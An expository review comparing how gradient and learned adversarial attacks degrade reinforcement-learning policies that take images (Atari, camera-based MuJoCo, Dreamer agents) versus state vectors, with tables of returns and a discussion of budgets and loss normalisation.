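In published studies, gradient attacks have pushed several Atari policies, which receive images, to the lowest possible score, while PPO walkers, which receive a state vector, usually keep a fraction of their return. Researchers initially expected image policies to be easier to attack because an image contains far more numbers than a state vector. Pattanaik and colleagues traced this expectation to work by Goodfellow and colleagues on image classifiers. The published losses seem to fit it, but the studies differ in so many other ways that the number of inputs may have little to do with the gap.

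### Why more inputs should help the attacker

In a linear model, an attacker who may change each of the d inputs by up to ε can change the output by at most

ε (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|) = ε d m

where m is the average absolute weight. If m stayed the same, going from Hopper's 11 inputs to the 21,168 numbers of an 84-by-84 colour image would multiply the effect by 1,924.

But m gets smaller as d grows. Engineers usually start a network with random weights of variance 1/d, which keeps its output at a similar size however many inputs it has. A typical weight is then about 1/√d, and the attacker's effect grows as ε√d. This reduces the image's disadvantage relative to Hopper from a factor of 1,924 to about 44. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) makes this argument about initial weights and proves that most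 common image networks show the √d growth before they are trained. In the paper's experiments, the growth persisted after training, even when the training included attacked images, but it faded as regularisation became stronger.

Even √d growth isn't inevitable. If an image is enlarged by copying each pixel into a block of four, a network can split each old weight equally among the four copies. Its output and the sum of its absolute weights stay the same, so the attacker gains nothing from the extra pixels.

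Experiments on image classifiers mostly support the expectation that larger inputs are easier to attack. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, compared the same images at several resolutions and found that attacks needed less distortion at higher resolutions. They left open whether the cause is the geometry of high-dimensional spaces or the design of the networks. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) also reports that robustness generally falls as images get larger, but very small images were also vulnerable to most of the attacks it tested.

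The linear argument predicts only how far a trained policy's output can move, not what the robot does next. At the standard budgets, ε√d is nearly six times as large on Humanoid as on Hopper, yet the strongest gradient attacks in the 2020 tests removed similar shares of PPO's return: about 77 percent on Hopper, 80 on Walker2d and 83 on Humanoid. Attacks on images also don't always need to change many pixels. In *Minimalistic Attacks* (2019), changing a single pixel switched a Breakout policy's action from right to left.

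### Atari policies from 2020 to 2025

The 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues also covers attacks on deep Q-networks (DQNs) that play Atari games. A DQN estimates a Q value for each joystick action and chooses the action with the highest value. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 1/255 of its range, which is one brightness level in an 8-bit image, and used ten PGD steps to make the network choose a different action. The mean return fell from 21 to −21 on Pong, from 34 to 0 on Freeway and from 1,308 to 56 on BankHeist.

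These figures are now mainly of historical interest. A year later, Sun and colleagues used their learned attack PA-AD to do similar damage with much smaller changes. In *SEBA* (2025), Huang, Jin and colleagues attacked policies trained with Rainbow, which adds several improvements to DQN. The table gives the lowest mean return under any attack in each study.

| Game | Victim | Budget | No attack | Lowest return |
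|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | DQN, 2020 | 1/255 | 21 | −21 |
| Pong | DQN, 2021 | 0.0002 | 21 | −21 |
| Pong | Rainbow, 2025 | 8/255 | 21 | −21 |
| Freeway | DQN, 2020 | 1/255 | 34 | 0 |
| Freeway | DQN, 2021 | 0.0003 | 34 | 9 |
| Freeway | Rainbow, 2025 | 8/255 | 34 | 6 |
| BankHeist | DQN, 2020 | 1/255 | 1,308 | 56 |
| RoadRunner | DQN, 2021 | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 0 |
| Alien | DQN, 2021 | 0.00075 | 1,623 | 256 |
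| Alien | Rainbow, 2025 | 8/255 | 8,858 | 443 |

The 2021 budget for Pong is about a twentieth of one brightness level. An 8-bit image can't store a change that small, so the attacker would have to alter the pixel values after the software rescales them to between 0 and 1.

The Rainbow results are harder to interpret. Huang, Jin and colleagues give 8/255 as the budget for all their attacks, but MAD still left the Rainbow policy with 15 points on Pong. Sun and colleagues measured the same 15 points for MAD on a DQN policy with a budget about 157 times smaller. Rainbow may be harder to attack, or the Atari tests may have used a smaller budget than the paper's general setting. (The paper also calls these victims PPO agents in one place, though its results list them as Rainbow.)

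### Why the percentages are not comparable

A DQN policy switches actions abruptly. If it assigns a value of 5.00 to moving the Pong paddle up and 4.99 to moving it down, an error that closes this gap of 0.01 reverses the paddle, while a slightly smaller error has no effect. A walker's torques change gradually, so a small error usually produces a slightly wrong torque, which the policy can often correct at the next step.

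The training algorithm also matters. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) found that Atari policies trained with TRPO and A3C seemed more resistant than the others it tested. Sun and colleagues attacked DQN and A2C, which is closely related to A3C and, like PPO, trains a policy alongside a state-value critic. In four of the five games they tested with both, the A2C policy kept a larger share of its score even though the attacker had a larger budget. On Pong, for example, A2C scored −13 under a budget of 0.0005, while DQN scored −21 under a budget of 0.0002. Part of the difference between Atari and MuJoCo losses may therefore come from the difference between DQN and PPO.

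The budgets also have different units. A pixel budget is a fraction of the brightness range, while the usual state-vector budget is a fraction of each input's standard deviation. The pixel rule allows as much error in a plain background pixel as in any other, but the state-vector rule would allow none because that pixel never varies.

Pixel budgets can still be roughly converted to standard deviations. A pixel value scaled to between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so a change of 1/255 is at least 0.008 standard deviations. Over 21,168 inputs, the error vector can reach a length of at least 1.1 in normalised units, compared with 0.25 on Hopper. At 8/255 it can reach at least 9.1. By this measure, a change too faint to notice in an image is a larger disturbance than the standard Hopper budget. The measure is crude because neighbouring pixels usually vary together and many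 pixels may not affect the policy.

A very low score can also hide how strong an attack is. Pong ends at −21 under a budget of 0.0002 and under a budget twenty times larger, so that score is a poor measure of how fragile the policy is. The smallest budget that halves the return would be a better measure.

### Normalising the loss

Pong's fall from 21 to −21 is a loss of 200 percent if we divide by the original score, which makes no sense beside Hopper's 77 percent. A better formula divides by the largest possible loss:

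normalised loss = (natural − attacked) / (natural − floor)

Here "natural" is the return without an attack and "floor" is the lowest possible return. The lowest score in Pong is −21, so its normalised loss is 42/42, or 100 percent. With a floor of zero, the normalised loss is also 100 percent in Freeway and 96 percent in BankHeist.

Hopper has no such obvious minimum return. The 2020 PPO policy had a return of 3,168 without an attack and 734 under the strongest attack. Its normalised loss depends heavily on which return we take as the worst outcome.

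| Floor for Hopper | Return at the floor | Normalised loss |
|---|---|---|
| The robot stands still for the whole episode | 1,000 | 112% |
| Lowest return under the direct learned adversary, 2021 | 636 | 96% |
| Lowest return under PA-AD, 2021 | 160 | 81% |
| Zero | 0 | 77% |
| The robot hops backwards as fast as it hopped forwards | −1,168 | 56% |

The lowest return found so far is a more defensible floor for measuring return losses than the return from standing still, but using it means that old results change whenever someone finds a stronger attack. Standing still can't be the floor because an attacked robot that falls early earns less. The return from hopping backwards at full speed may be impossible for an attacker to cause within the perturbation budget.

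Zero is an especially poor floor for Ant because its return can be negative. The RS attack on the ordinary PPO Ant caused a loss of 95 percent with a floor of zero, but only 66 percent with a floor of −2,580, the return Sun and colleagues later reached with PA-AD.

The floor doesn't affect the ranking of attacks on a single policy, because it changes all their losses in the same proportion. But it can reverse a comparison between tasks, so anyone who claims that Pong policies are more fragile than Hopper policies needs to state which floors they used.

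### Misread images and weak strategies

In 2021 Zhang and colleagues suggested that attacks can exploit two different weaknesses. The first is a vulnerability of the function approximator, meaning the neural network. A Pong network, for example, has to extract the ball's position and velocity from the pixels, and a faint pattern of errors can make its estimates wrong even though the ball is still plainly visible. The second is an intrinsic weakness of the policy, which can remain even if the agent extracts every feature perfectly. A walker's state vector already contains the joint angles and velocities, so the attacker can falsify them directly, and the walker may fall even if the policy responds sensibly to the false values.

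The second weakness appears in their grid world, which uses no neural network. The victim follows an optimal policy stored as a table, but it still walks into traps when the adversary misreports its position by one square.

For example, suppose the safe route goes up one square and then right, and there is a trap to the right of the starting square. If the adversary reports that the agent is already in the upper square, the agent turns right one step early and lands in the trap. Both entries in the table are correct. The best action differs between the two neighbouring squares, so any good policy for this route has to change its action between them.

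Training for stable outputs partly tests this distinction, because it should help most when the network is the main problem. On Pong, SA-DQN, the DQN counterpart of SA-PPO, kept all 21 points at 1/255, even when Zhang and colleagues increased the attack from ten PGD steps to fifty. On other games, the version of SA-DQN trained with PGD kept only part of its score, with 1,006 of 1,245 points on BankHeist and 20,402 of 34,032 on RoadRunner.

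On Hopper, SA-PPO kept only about a third of its return under the strongest gradient attack. In 2021 Zhang and colleagues penalised changes in the action more heavily, but no setting made the policy as robust as one trained against a learned adversary. At the heaviest penalty, the return without an attack was only 1,436. This suggests that Hopper needs to react sharply to some small changes in its state, and that a smoother network loses that ability.

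Still, the distinction between exploiting the network and exploiting the policy's strategy only partly matches the one between pixels and state vectors. One version of SA-PPO kept 92 percent of its return on Humanoid under the strongest gradient attack, so much of the ordinary policy's fragility there probably came from the network. In Pong, a budget of 1/255 is too small for the attacker to erase the ball and draw it somewhere else. With a large enough budget, the attacker could do that and exploit the policy's strategy, as in the grid world, even if the network read the altered image perfectly.

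### The same kinds of robot seen through a camera

Attacks on image-based MuJoCo policies are much closer to the walker tests than attacks on Atari policies are. Huang, Jin and colleagues attacked policies for five image-based MuJoCo tasks. They trained the policies with DrQ-SAC, a version of soft actor-critic that learns from altered copies of its camera images. Each attacker could change every colour value by up to 8/255. Huang, Jin and colleagues averaged the results over ten random seeds. Scores in these tasks run from 0 to 1,000.

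The table includes four attacks that researchers developed for state vectors, and SEBA, the paper's own attack.

| Task | No attack | Critic-guided | MAD | PA-AD | Direct learned adversary | SEBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | 859 | 118 | 29 | 147 | 272 | 2 |
| Walker Walk | 944 | 231 | 150 | 324 | 631 | 36 |
| Walker Run | 718 | 117 | 39 | 186 | 326 | 17 |
| Reacher Hard | 871 | 214 | 26 | 45 | 593 | 0.3 |
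| Hopper Stand | 850 | 9 | 1 | 25 | 332 | 1 |

On images, MAD removed between 84 and almost 100 percent of the return and was the strongest of the four older attacks on every task. On state vectors, both learned adversaries were stronger than MAD against all four ordinary PPO policies. Huang, Jin and colleagues conclude that attacks designed for state vectors get weaker on images, which fits the results for the learned adversaries but not for MAD.

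The direct adversary probably performs poorly mainly because the input is so large that it has to set about 21,000 numbers at every step. It also did poorly on the Atari game Pong, where it only reduced DQN's score from 21 to 20, while PA-AD reduced it to −21. MAD doesn't have to search for these numbers because the victim's gradient gives a direction for every pixel at once.

PA-AD's weaker results on the image-based robots may be partly due to how Huang, Jin and colleagues adapted it. The original version follows the victim's gradients at every step to find the false observation. They gave it the same image-generating network as SEBA, and report that their version made no queries to the victim during the attack. The generator therefore seems to have replaced the gradient search, so the original PA-AD might have done better.

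SEBA doesn't use the victim's gradients either. It trains a generator to produce false images and a critic to estimate the return that follows them, while another network pushes the generator towards changes that look natural. SEBA's critic learns from episodes under attack, and the RS critic learns from unattacked ones. Training SEBA's critic on clean images instead raised the victim's return from 36 to 118 on Walker Walk and from 2 to 19 on Cheetah Run. This supports the suspicion that RS is weaker because its critic's training data include so little of what happens once an attack begins.

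The most comparable state-vector results come from Nakanishi and colleagues, who also attacked soft actor-critic policies in 2025. MAD barely reduced return on Hopper, but cut it by 27 percent on Walker2d and 70 percent on HalfCheetah. With image inputs, it cut return by 84 and 95 percent on the two Walker tasks and by 97 percent on Cheetah Run. However, the rewards and attack budgets differ. The image error can reach a length of at least 9.1 in normalised units, compared with 0.21 for Walker2d and 0.62 for HalfCheetah. The larger disturbance could account for the whole difference in return losses.

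MAD doesn't always cause large return losses in image policies. The image-based walker that Wang and colleagues attacked lost less than 2 percent of its return. The SEBA comparison also has no random-noise control, so we don't know how much of the damage ordinary camera noise of the same size would have done.

### World-model agents

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARB4WM*, did include random noise. They tested four agents from the Dreamer family, which compress camera images into an internal state and learn to predict how that state will change. The benchmark has ten robot-arm tasks and ten control tasks, including walking, balancing and reaching. Each attack used one or ten gradient steps, and the team averaged the results over 20 runs.

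The attacks had five aims: to change the action distribution (as MAD does), make the actions more random, lower the critic's value estimate, shift the internal state, or make that state differ from the agent's prediction. The last of these, the dynamics attack, was the most damaging in only 4 of the 80 combinations of agent and task, but it still did far more harm than noise on the ten control tasks.

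| Agent | No attack | Random noise | Dynamics attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | 0.943 | 0.804 | 0.402 |
| R2-Dreamer | 0.929 | 0.819 | 0.421 |
| Dreamer-InfoNCE | 0.903 | 0.763 | 0.382 |
| Dreamer-Pro | 0.859 | 0.597 | 0.301 |

A perfect score is 1. The attacked scores are averages over a range of budgets that starts at zero, so they understate the damage at the largest budgets. Noise alone reduced Dreamer-Pro's score by 30 percent from its unattacked level and the other agents' scores by 12 to 16 percent. R2-Dreamer, the most robust agent overall, scored 0.351 under the MAD-like attack and 0.350 under the attack that lowers the value estimate.

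Lowering the value estimate was the most damaging attack in 32 of the 80 combinations, more than any other. This is surprising because the V-guided attack did little to most PPO walkers. A likely explanation is that the Dreamer policy and critic share the same internal state. An image that lowers the critic's estimate has to change that state, and the policy then acts on the changed version. Zhang, Tan and colleagues point out that Dreamer agents use value estimates to judge imagined futures and train their policies, but the weights stay fixed during the attack, so a lower estimate can't change the policy through training.

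The attack's timing also mattered. On four control tasks with budgets up to 0.12, lowering R2-Dreamer's value estimate in every frame left a score of 0.442, compared with 0.678 when only the first half of the episode was attacked and 0.737 when only the second half was. The team attributes the difference between the halves to false information that persists in the agent's memory. Part of the cause may be simpler, because a robot knocked over by an early attack stays in a bad position after the attack stops, whether or not its policy has a memory.

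The benchmark also includes a little direct evidence that pixel attacks disrupt how a policy uses its image. Zhang, Tan and colleagues covered small patches of one frame from a reaching task and measured how much the action changed. On average, the target region accounted for 3.4 percent of the policies' total sensitivity without an attack and 2.3 percent with one. The attacked policies therefore relied less on the part of the image that showed where to reach, though a single frame can't show how general this is.

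None of these studies compares a state-vector policy with an image policy trained for the same task by the same algorithm and attacked under equivalent budgets. The 2020 and 2021 papers cover both kinds of input but use different tasks and algorithms for each, and the image-based MuJoCo and world-model studies do not attack state-vector policies. A matched experiment would also need a rule for equating the budgets. One option is to choose budgets at which random noise reduces both policies' returns by the same percentage, and then measure how much more a gradient attack reduces each.
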